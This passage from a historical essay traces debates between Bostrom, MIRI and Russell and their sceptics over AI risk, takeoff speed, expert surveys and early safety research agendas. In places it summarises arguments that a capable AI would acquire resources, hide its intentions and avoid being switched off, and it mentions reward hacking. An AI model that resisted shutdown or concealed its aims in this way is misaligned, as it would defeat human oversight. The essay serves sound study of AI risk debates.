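On ethics, he repeated Yudkowsky's 2013 point that an AI could understand human morality without adopting it. But Davis wanted designers to instruct the machine to act on what it understood, so he was not assuming that understanding alone would make it good.

Bensinger's better answer was about when the designers would write that instruction. If they write it before the machine understands people, they have to define terms like "preference" in code themselves. They could wait until it understands people, but then they need an earlier safeguard to make sure it obeys. Davis offers no solution to this problem, though he observes that Bostrom's solutions also need an AI with a very powerful understanding. Davis's proposal resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents, so MIRI would not have dismissed the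 idea.

Bensinger did not respond to the most cautious part of Davis's review, where Davis said he would accept rules that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence, similar to the Asilomar guidelines for research on recombinant DNA. Davis objected to Bostrom's assumption that superintelligence is coming and that people can only try to make it moral.

Davis thanks Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, for feedback and discussion, so an agenda author had heard the objections before the review came out. A member of Muehlhauser's staff wrote the reply, which does not seem to have settled much. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis still disagreed with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Russell about, among other things, the relation between intelligence and power.

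### Brooks and Searle on distant AI and conscious machines

In his blog post "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", Brooks wrote that people who worried about AI had confused real progress on one aspect of it with the far harder task of building a machine that has feelings and a will. He compared AI with flight. Winged aircraft are more than a century old, but engineers had only recently made one land on a branch. Faster computers alone were not enough for this, and the engineers also had to work out the mathematics of stalling. With spectacular luck, he wrote, the next thirty years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

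Searle argued in his review of *Superintelligence* that a machine can't have a malicious motive unless it is conscious, and that computers are not conscious. In his view, the chess computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it had no idea that it was playing.

Muehlhauser answered both kinds of objection, without naming either man, in *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, December 2014). He wrote that he and Bostrom expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to start early because they thought it would take several decades, and they feared that a machine would cause harm as a side effect of pursuing its goals, not from malice. He conceded that this did not prove the danger was serious, because the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of research,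 or the world might deal with them as it had dealt with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Bensinger named both critics in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (8 January 2015). He agreed with Brooks that faster computers would not produce general intelligence by themselves, but pointed out that Bostrom had never said they would. Bostrom even thought the AI researchers he had surveyed gave too little probability to late arrival dates.

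He also found a contradiction in Brooks's argument. Brooks cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks concluded that everybody was guessing, then told people to relax. Sotala commented on the post that the analysis was a reason not to be confident in either direction. Sotala was right, because Brooks's forecast was also a guess.

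The comparison with flight is harder to dismiss. If AI progresses as aircraft did, through gradual, hard-won gains in understanding, people should have time to notice a danger and deal with it. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), Brooks later drew this conclusion himself, saying that people will see existential risks coming. Bostrom expects much less warning because he thinks AI will take over the work of improving AI. His dispute with Brooks therefore depends on whether takeoff will be fast, as Yudkowsky's dispute with Steinhardt did in 2013.

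Russell answered Brooks and other sceptics himself. He was concerned about machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal, whether or not they are conscious. If a goal depends on only some of the things a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a program divides 100 units of river water between a factory and the river's fish, which need 30 units to survive. If its only goal is to maximise the factory's output, and more water always means more output, it will give the factory all 100 and the fish will die, even though harming them is not part of its goal.

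Bensinger cited the case of Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software that nobody supposes was malicious. He also used Searle's own example, Deep Blue, arguing that someone whose life depended on beating it would care how well it chose its moves, not whether it knew what chess was.

Bostrom had addressed this objection before Searle made it. He writes in the book that his definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open, and in a footnote he names Searle and adds that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" seems irrelevant to his concerns. Bensinger added both passages to his post in February 2015 and noted that Searle mentions neither. Searle may be right about consciousness, but a machine could cause the kind of harm Bostrom describes without being conscious.

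Other readers also thought that critics were attacking views Bostrom did not hold. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, complains that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas are common. Davis is a partial exception, since *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence*, by a writer with very little connection to MIRI or FHI, says he did not significantly misrepresent Bostrom.

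### The conference in Puerto Rico

About 80 AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, at a conference that ended three days before Bensinger's reply to Brooks and Searle appeared. The Future of Life Institute held it with support from the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The organisers invited no journalists and applied a strict form of the Chatham House rule, which kept each person's talk and remarks private unless that person agreed to release them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) therefore gives the programme and the names of the people in a group photograph, but not what people said in the discussions.

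Tegmark (2015), the institute's president, was more interested in action than in opinions about AI, and wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the most interesting question is "what we do about it". This was a sensible approach for people who disagreed, since they could agree on useful research without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

The programme covered four subjects: the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, an intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. On Sunday morning, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University were among the speakers on whether, how and when human-level AI would happen. Bostrom, Tallinn, Elon Musk and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman spoke at the three-hour afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College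 London and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The organisers asked them what an intelligence explosion would lead to, whether people could contain the resulting machine, and whether Friendly AI was possible.

Several doubters took part:

- Selman had been co-chair, with Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, of the panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion in 2009.
- Thomas Dietterich, the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was on the law and ethics panel.
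- Robin Hanson, who rejected Bostrom's fast takeoff, was on the economics panel.
- Steinhardt, who had argued with MIRI in 2013, is in the photograph, as are Soares and Muehlhauser.

Horvitz was on the scientific organising committee, but he appears neither in the photograph nor among the biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI*, so he may not have travelled to Puerto Rico. Davis, Brooks, Searle and Etzioni are also missing from both, and from the programme. The biographies are incomplete, since they leave out Yudkowsky, but it seems that none of these four critics of Bostrom's book attended. Bostrom did meet other respected sceptics there.

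The institute's researchers and allies kept up these contacts. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, describes a "spirited" public discussion on 30 June 2015 about whether superintelligent computers were really a threat. Russell and Soares appeared with the AI researchers Manuela Veloso and Ronald Arkin, and with Robert Atkinson, president of the think tank that hosted the event. Bostrom also helped organise a session on the future of AI at that year's SciFoo meeting, according to Future of Life Institute's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015). One of his co-organisers was Gary Marcus, whom Davis had thanked for feedback on his own review.

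### How far the Research Priorities document met the sceptics

The open letter and the Research Priorities document came out shortly after the conference. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dewey then worked, he, Russell and Tegmark wrote the first drafts, and the texts reflect many of the priorities discussed in Puerto Rico. Russell and colleagues also credit János Kramár and Richard Mallah with major input. They thank Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Shanahan and Muehlhauser for feedback, so both sceptics and MIRI's director advised on the document.

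The conference programme and the document share a joke. The programme says that if self-driving cars halve the 32,000 annual traffic deaths in the United States, the manufacturers will get 16,000 lawsuits rather than 16,000 thank-you notes. In the document, the numbers are 40,000 and 20,000. This confirms that the texts are related, but Tegmark helped to organise the conference and write the document, so the shared joke may not show that other participants had any influence.

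The order of topics looks like a compromise. The short-term half comes first, and a reader who doubts that superintelligence is coming can support all of it. The argument for the long-term half is conditional and doesn't predict that superintelligence will arrive. Russell and colleagues ask for a "modest investment", whereas Davis understood Bostrom to be saying that controlling superintelligence must be a top priority for mankind.

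"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" is just as careful about the intelligence explosion. It introduces the idea mostly through quotations, beginning with the AAAI panel's statement of its "overall skepticism". It then quotes the same panel's view that more research would be valuable, both to define an intelligence explosion better and to understand how complex programs behave. It also quotes questions from a Stanford study about whether people could lose control of superintelligent systems. It suggests that researchers might "extend or critique" MIRI's approach, which leaves room for those who think MIRI is wrong.

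MIRI still got much of what it wanted. The long-term half recommends research on decision theory, logical uncertainty, self-modifying systems and corrigibility, and cites MIRI's papers on them. It also includes one of Bostrom's central arguments, that a system pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources. Sceptics who supported the document were therefore supporting research on the problem Bostrom had raised, without endorsing his estimate of its importance.

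Russell and colleagues do argue directly with anyone who thinks the chance is negligible. They cite the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. This shows that a great expert can be wrong about his own field, but it is a single case, and they picked it because he was wrong. Experts also often expect things too soon, as in the 95 predictions that Brooks cited. Both kinds of error are reasons to be uncertain, which is enough to support the document's modest claim.

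It is hard to tell whether sceptics caused any of this moderation. The acknowledgements show that Russell and his colleagues heard from Dietterich and Horvitz, but no earlier draft has turned up to show what either man changed. Russell may not have needed persuading, because his reply to Brooks and others did not rely on early dates either. Russell and his colleagues end the document by rejecting the charge that its agenda is "anti-AI", so some people had evidently complained, but they do not say who.

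Dietterich and Horvitz published an article in 2015. They accepted the case for safety research but ranked problems closer to existing systems ahead of superintelligence. They were still cautious the following January at a symposium at New York University. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2016) reports that Dietterich talked at length about the remaining obstacles, while Horvitz warned that human-level AI might be quite far off because people know so little about the human mind. Selman was more optimistic about progress than Horvitz, his former co-chair. He said a good number of AI researchers could see systems covering perhaps 90% of human intelligence within a few decades.

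No agenda author is known to have replied to Dietterich and Horvitz's article. A reply mattered less than it did for Davis or Brooks, because Dietterich and Horvitz could support most of the research that Russell and colleagues proposed. They still disagreed with Bostrom about how much of it should concern superintelligence, and Russell and colleagues did not specify how to divide the money. This question soon became a practical one, when Musk gave $10 million for a grant programme after the conference.

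### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni attacked Bostrom's evidence on 20 September 2016 in an MIT Technology Review article, "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He complained that Bostrom's main source on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys, then presented a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI sent a single question in March 2016 to 193 of its fellows, researchers with a long record of important work in AI. The AAAI quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when they thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty of them (41%) answered.

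Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers in 2013. The two surveys measured different things:

| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person | Superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field |
| Form of the answer | The years by which its chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, if science continues without interruption | One of four periods |
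| Result | Medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070 | Within 10 years: 0%; in 10 to 25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
| Effect on humanity | Probabilities for five outcomes, with averages of 40% for "on balance good" and 8% for "existential catastrophe" | No question |

Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He added the 67.5% to the 25% who answered "never" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

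Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the people who were not worried. Russell replied with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale and a research associate at Bostrom's institute. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they point out that Etzioni never asked anyone about a threat. Bostrom did ask, and more than half of his respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell also argue that dismissing a danger because it is distant would mean ignoring the risks of climate change too.

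They argue that the results agree with Bostrom's, and a simple calculation supports them. A researcher might give human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024 and a 50% chance by 2050, the medians in Bostrom's survey. If the chance rises in a straight line between those dates, it reaches about 36% by 2041, 25 years after Etzioni's survey. She would think that human-level AI will probably take longer than that and superintelligence longer still, so she would tick "more than 25 years". Etzioni would then count her as unconcerned, despite that 36% chance of human-level AI within the period. The Future of Humanity Institute says that a more detailed analysis by Dafoe and Russell also found the two sets of results similar.

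Bostrom's survey is not very solid evidence either, because people who think a survey about superintelligence is silly may not answer it, and those who do answer may be unusually interested. The organisers warned in their invitation, reprinted in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody replied. They urged people to answer even, or especially, if they considered the exercise "futile or misguided". They also said that Bostrom would use the results in a book with the word "Dangers" in its subtitle, which may have put some people off.

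The same answers can also support very different summaries. Muehlhauser had reported the averages, while Dafoe and Russell chose the more alarming fact about the 15% threshold. Asking directly about disaster can influence people too. Dietterich later made this objection to another survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, arguing that asking about the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

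Etzioni had also written that gloomy predictions often overlook the benefits of AI, such as fewer car accidents and medical errors. Dafoe and Russell replied that this was no better than telling engineers who study nuclear meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity. They added that Bostrom expects enormous benefits if people succeed in controlling AI.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting in his article an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that he had also apologised to Bostrom by e-mail and that Bostrom had graciously accepted. This is the only direct exchange on record between Bostrom and any of the four critics. Etzioni conceded less on the substance, repeating that scientists should judge claims about risk by data and that his article had offered unique data. He did not explain how a question about dates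 could show what experts thought about danger.

Bostrom and Etzioni had a chance to talk soon afterwards, at the Future of Life Institute's next AI conference, held in 2017 at Asilomar in California. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) lists both men among the attendees.

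## Economists: Hanson, Caplan and the labour-market researchers

Steinhardt and Brooks doubted that AI would improve too fast for people to respond, but the most detailed case against fast takeoff came from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a research associate at Bostrom's institute. His colleague Bryan Caplan agreed with him. Labour-market researchers such as Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee and Michael Osborne studied automation, which would affect jobs whether takeoff was fast or slow.

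### Hanson's case against a single winner

Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost all mental work better than people, though he thought this might take centuries. He also expected growth to speed up enormously, as by his count it already had about four times, with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. The next speed-up might cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month. But he could not accept a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that starts out weaker than one person with ordinary tools and can take over the world a few weeks later.

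Hanson thought of intelligence as the ability to do many different mental tasks, each of which needs many specialised modules. A system that does well at all of them probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. Teams find improvements a few at a time and usually sell them, which pays for their next project and lets others build on their work. A project that keeps its discoveries secret gives up that revenue. He compared believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry, when in fact industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

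Hanson also drew on his nine years as an AI researcher, during which he never saw a system's overall design make a huge difference compared with other reasonable designs. That experience had ended twenty years before he wrote about it in 2014, so it was weak evidence about the neural networks of that year. He allowed one possible exception, which was that a lot of intelligence might move from people to machines at once if engineers learned to run copies of scanned human brains as software.

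### Bostrom's formula and the assumption Hanson rejected

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the speed of takeoff with a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

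Suppose a system scores 100 on an ability scale. Its developers put in 100 units of effort a month, and each extra point takes 20 units, so the system gains 100/20 = 5 points a month. Now suppose the system also contributes 2 units of effort a month for every point of its ability. The gain rises to (100 + 200)/20 = 15 points a month and keeps rising as the system improves. But if the effort needed for each point also grows in proportion to the points already gained, most of this acceleration disappears.

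| | Only people work on it | The system helps, and each point takes the same effort | The system helps, but each point gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly gain at 100 points | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Monthly gain at 1,000 points | 5 | 105 | 10.5 |
| Time from 100 to 1,000 points | 15 years | About 19 months | Nearly 7 years |

Bostrom expected something like the middle column or faster. He thought that once a system did most of the work of improving itself, the effort going into improvement would climb steeply while the difficulty would not rise much.

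Hanson's objection concerns the rest of the world, which the table leaves out. Suppose everyone else puts 100,000 units a month into improving their own software. In the middle column, the project's total effort grows by about 10% a month, so it would take nearly five years to catch up even if nobody else made any progress. If other firms use similar systems and their effort also grows by 10% a month, the project never catches up. Hanson rejected the assumption that self-improvement would greatly increase one project's optimisation power without helping its competitors nearly as much. He also thought recalcitrance would be high for any small team, because it would have to improve thousands of modules.

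The formula is useful for stating this disagreement but can't settle it. A forum post, *What is optimization power, formally?*, criticises Bostrom for defining optimisation power only by its place in the formula. A gain of 5 points a month might come from 100 units of effort at a difficulty of 20 or from 50 units at a difficulty of 10, and nobody had a way to measure effort and difficulty separately.

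### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2013

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about self-improving AI on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and they later collected the debate in an e-book. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to put his side in a form economists could work with. He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, where the key number was k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Similarly, if each improvement to an AI leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies out. If k is far above 1, the AI's ability grows explosively. Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson the view that k is slightly above 1 and that the whole economy, not any single AI, drives the growth. He added that Hanson had not confirmed this description.

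The two men also disagreed about method. Hanson preferred the "outside view", predicting an event from the record of similar events instead of from a detailed story about how it will happen. For example, people estimate when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they just recall when they finished last year. Yudkowsky wanted to model the causes of a trend, because the trend may stop when its causes change. He appealed to the economist Robert Lucas, who pointed out in 1976 that the known trade-off between inflation and unemployment had shifted once the central bank tried to exploit it.

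His example was Moore's Law, by which human engineers had doubled the power of computers about every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9, the one after that 4.5, and so on. The total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months,

by which time computers would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky didn't believe the figure. He thought it showed only that research should go much faster when researchers can speed themselves up. Hanson's answer to this sort of reasoning was that it is far too easy to invent new abstractions, and that people should test them on familiar subjects before using them to predict the distant future. This is a sound warning, but the outside view also requires a judgment about which past events are similar. The rise of humans is on Hanson's own list of past transitions, and chimpanzees did not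 share in the gains.

Yudkowsky used the chimpanzees to address Hanson's main point directly. He asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the others, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China could grow at 8% a year by importing what richer countries already knew, while Australia grew at 3%. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to another species. The question was therefore whether AI projects would be more like countries or more like species. They would be more like species if they were few, kept secrets and had designs too different to exchange parts.

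Yudkowsky partly accepted Hanson's view on this question. Open-source chess programs had progressed faster because programmers shared their improvements, and he said that this and Hanson's argument had "shifted me significantly" towards taking a shared takeoff seriously. He still expected a local one, mainly because he thought the returns to self-improvement would be so large that a lead of a few days could become decisive. He based this partly on the fact that evolution took much less time to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than to produce *Homo erectus*. That is some evidence against a sudden rise in difficulty near human level, but it has no bearing on whether rival projects would share what they learned.

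Yudkowsky also argued that even in a shared takeoff, people would need at least some of the AIs to care about them. Nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain, so people would be like the inhabitants of a poor country closed to foreign investment. If Hanson was right, alignment would be less of an all-or-nothing task for one project, but somebody would still have to work out how to align AIs.

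When Yudkowsky announced the report, he called it a more coherent successor to the 2008 debate and hoped that economists would work on its open problems. He had answered Hanson's objection at length, and slightly changed his mind, before any of the agendas appeared.

### Bostrom's silence and the technical agendas

Bostrom drew on Hanson's work in his first chapter, which gives Hanson's estimates of how long economies took to double in the past. But when Hanson read the book in 2014, he found that its 300 pages hardly mentioned his main objection. He wrote a post called "I Still Don't Get Foom" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had also read a few dozen reviews and found the objection in only two, both on Goodreads. He joked that everyone else apparently understood something he didn't, and asked readers what he was missing. In November he added that Bostrom's analysis of the consequences was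 thoughtful, but that Bostrom simply assumed readers would think foom likely enough to be worth analysing.

This is a little unfair, since the formula belongs to an argument about speed, and the argument in Hanson's post is about competitors. Bostrom expected the gaps between AI projects to resemble those between the countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, which were years or decades. If a takeoff lasts only months, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. But this argument already assumes a fast takeoff. It also compares AI projects to weapons programmes that governments kept secret, whereas companies usually sell their software. One reader who commented on *Superintelligence 6* was unconvinced by the argument about speed as well, writing that an AI might gain quickly from existing computers and text, but only once, and that cheaper hardware helps every other software project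 too.

Bostrom does not seem to have replied publicly to Hanson's post. He almost certainly knew of the objection, since Hanson was linked to his institute and both men were in Puerto Rico in January 2015. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still held that most innovation consists of many little things and that AI was unlikely to arrive in one large lump without much warning.

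The technical agendas don't appear to answer Hanson. Soares and Fallenstein rely on Bostrom's book, which Hanson thought had skipped the hardest step. Russell and colleagues take no position on takeoff and never mention him. However, most of the problems in these agendas could arise even if Hanson is right. The office robot in *Concrete Problems* can knock over a vase, and the novel-writing machine in MIRI's machine-learning agenda can plagiarise, however fast AI improves.

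Hanson's argument has more force against MIRI's reasons for starting with theory. If thousands of firms improve AI together over decades, engineers have time for the repeated testing that Steinhardt wanted, and less need to get the foundations right in advance. MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda therefore needed an answer to Hanson more than *Concrete Problems* did. Yudkowsky had written one the year before, but the agenda did not direct readers to it.

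### Caplan's challenge

Caplan was more sceptical than Hanson. In a 2013 Econlib blog post, he agreed that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible. He wrote that clever people don't become cleverer over time, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off.

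Neither point is strong. A program might be able to rewrite its own code, which people can't do with their brains. And a process can improve a lot before it levels off. If the first improvement adds 100 points and each later one adds 90% as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 1,000 points.

In March 2016 Caplan raised a broader objection on Econlib (2016). He listed five forces that he said had worked wonders so far, though people had imagined each ending in catastrophe: industrialisation, population growth, computers, nuclear physics and immigration. He recommended starting from the base rate of disasters, which he thought extremely low, then asking how long things had gone well and how long people had been predicting doom. He challenged anyone who feared only some of these catastrophes to explain why those were more convincing than the rest.

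Yudkowsky took up the challenge in a guest post on the same blog on 29 March. Yudkowsky (2016) asked which of four statements Caplan denied:

1. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so AIs are not automatically nice.
2. An AI doesn't have to hate people to harm them, because most goals give it reasons to acquire resources and hide its intentions.
3. AIs might gain ability very rapidly, get very far ahead of people, or both.
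4. Together, these make unfriendly AI a critical problem to solve.

On base rates, Yudkowsky argued that if astronomers saw a giant asteroid heading for Earth, nobody would expect the long rise in living standards to deflect it. He also reused the swapped barrel example from his 2013 argument with Steinhardt. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on base rates alone. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the corresponding laws for AI would not seem as clear to most people as they did to him.

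Caplan (2016) responded to each statement. He accepted the second and agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He rejected the third, at least in spirit, because he thought Hanson had won the debate with Yudkowsky. He also complained that "possibility" could mean anything and asked for a probability with a date. He rejected the fourth because nobody is automatically nice, including people. He found it plausible that some AIs would be dangerous, but only because governments would deliberately build them that way, and this frightened him no more than the nasty governments that already existed.

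This doesn't fit well with Caplan's acceptance of the second statement, which implies that a machine could be dangerous without anyone intending it. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked him whether he thought that a machine obsessed with paperclips would be harmless even if it was cleverer than people, that it would never become much cleverer, or that nobody would build one by accident. Caplan's best reply would have been that such a machine could not do much damage if it never got far ahead of everyone else. That would have brought them back to takeoff, on which Yudkowsky had only asserted a possibility in this exchange and Caplan had only referred to Hanson.

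Yudkowsky agreed that only probabilities mattered. He said that nobody had good knowledge of when general AI would arrive, but that he seemed to be planning for it in 8 to 40 years. He was unusually definite about speed, saying he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still going on as normal two years after a machine could pass for human in any one-hour conversation.

In January 2017, Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world before 1 January 2030. According to Caplan (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky would pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if it had not. Invested at 3% a year after inflation, $100 would grow to about $147 over the same 13 years. The bet therefore offered Caplan a better expected return than that investment if the chance of survival was above 147/200, or about 73%. It was a poor test of their disagreement, because most of Yudkowsky's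 planning range of 2024 to 2056 fell after the deadline and the terms did not mention how fast AI would improve.

### Jobs and inequality in the Research Priorities document

The labour-market researchers had an easier time. Russell and colleagues put economics first among their short-term priorities, ahead of law, ethics and computer science, and proposed four subjects for research:

- *Forecasting.* They ask which jobs machines will take over and in what order, and cite Osborne's study with Carl Frey. They also cite work by Brynjolfsson, McAfee and Michael Spence for the concern that automation may concentrate income among a few people, and warn that the resulting gaps may follow lines of race, class and gender.
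- *Disruption of other markets.* AI that predicts people's behaviour could upset finance, insurance and many consumer markets.
- *Policy.* The options include changes to education, apprenticeships, public works, the minimum wage, taxes and a basic income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee had suggested encouraging industries that need a lot of labour and using the wealth from AI to support people without enough work.
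- *Measurement.* Output per person may be a poor guide to how well people live in a heavily automated economy.

The discussion of policy goes beyond money. Russell and colleagues point out that some groups have lived comfortably without having to work, from ancient aristocrats to many citizens of Qatar today. But they cite research that links unemployment to unhappiness, and ask which policies and customs could break the link.

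Some of the people the document cites helped with its text. The acknowledgements name Brynjolfsson, Osborne and James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, the lead author of a cited report on disruptive technologies. McAfee is not among them, but he may have contributed in conversation, since he and Brynjolfsson both appear in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. No record shows who contributed which questions.

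These researchers had not objected to work on superintelligence, so Russell and colleagues had no criticism to answer. They could add the economists' questions to a long list without anyone having to give anything up. Economists who met AI safety researchers remained very concerned about jobs. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) reports that most of the economists there thought technological unemployment was already happening. A few mentioned new research by Daron Acemoglu, which found that industrial robots had reduced employment and wages in the parts of the United States most exposed to them.

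Russell and colleagues' economics section covers jobs, markets and policy. The intelligence explosion comes much later, in the discussion of how to control advanced systems. Whether one AI project could outgrow all the others depends largely on how innovations spread and who profits from them. Hanson and Yudkowsky had both treated this as a question for economists, but Russell and colleagues left it off their list of questions for economists.

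## Google Brain's Concrete Problems and the fairness researchers

Russell and colleagues included labour-market researchers' questions in their agenda, but *Concrete Problems* did less for fairness researchers. Amodei and colleagues "strongly support" work on fairness but treat accidents as "another class of problem", so they leave fairness outside the paper's scope. How much this matters depends on where they drew the boundary and whether any fairness researcher had objected to it.

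### What counts as an accident

In an accident, a designer has some task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for that task produces results that are harmful and unexpected. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by the point at which something went wrong:

- *The objective is wrong.* Negative side effects and reward hacking belong here. The harm would occur even if the system had unlimited data and learned perfectly.
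- *The designer can recognise good results but can't afford to check them often.* The system then extrapolates badly from the few results somebody has checked. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- *The objective is right, but the learning goes wrong.* The data may be too few or badly chosen, or the model too simple. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong here.

In its section on side effects, *Concrete Problems* tries to turn a worry into an experiment. The designer of the office robot could add a penalty for breaking vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. The paper therefore considers penalising any change to the room, compared with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. It notes that a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident too. It also considers penalising the robot's influence, measured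 by how precisely it can control its surroundings. But by that measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses counts for only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not press it.

This practical approach also distinguishes the paper from the work of Bostrom and MIRI, which three of its authors had already criticised in private. Amodei and colleagues argue that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent agents, and that such extreme cases can lead to imprecise speculation. They cite Davis's review of *Superintelligence*, with which they partly agree, and a discussion of the book by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence.

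"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five works from MIRI and four from the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community". It says that MIRI has studied some of the same problems, "albeit at a more philosophical level", and has not focused much on modern machine learning. The paper thus distinguishes its work from MIRI's, but it does not give a comparable explanation for fairness research.

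### Fairness among six neighbouring topics

Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues list six other topics they consider closely related to, or overlapping with, accidents. They give each a one-line question and some references.

| Topic | Question | Works cited | Subjects of the works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | How can people apply machine learning to sensitive data, such as medical records? | 2 | Methods that limit what a system reveals about any one person |
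| Fairness | How can people make sure that systems don't discriminate? | 6 | Discrimination in data mining, prediction and hiring |
| Security | What can an adversary do to a system? | 6 | Attacks on training data and on finished systems |
| Abuse | How can people prevent the use of machine learning to attack or harm others? | 1 | The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons |
| Transparency | How can people understand what complicated systems are doing? | 4 | Pictures of what neural networks have learned |
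| Policy | How should people predict and respond to economic and social effects? | 4 | Automation, jobs and the law of robotics |

"Concrete Problems" cites six works on fairness, as many as on security and more than on any of the other four topics, but only about 3.5% of its 170 references. The oldest is from 2008 and the newest, on hiring, is from 2016. One of the six, "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012), by Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and others, tries to express mathematically the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly.

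Amodei and colleagues thus knew about technical research on fairness. They write that work on all six topics "has both urgency and great promise" and expect it to intersect fruitfully with their own. None of them wrote any of the fairness papers, but Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the four works on transparency, and Steinhardt co-wrote one of the six on security. They may have left fairness to others simply because they knew less about it.

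*Concrete Problems* gives one reason for its choice of subject. It suggests that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they become serious only with complex agents in complex surroundings. This is a good reason to write about a neglected problem, and MIRI had given a similar one for its own topics, but it doesn't explain why discrimination by a machine-learning system should be classed separately from accidents.

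### Whether a biased risk score is an accident

A month before *Concrete Problems* appeared, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published a study of COMPAS, a system sold by Northpointe that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS gives a score from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, none of them about race, which are answered either by the defendant or from criminal records.

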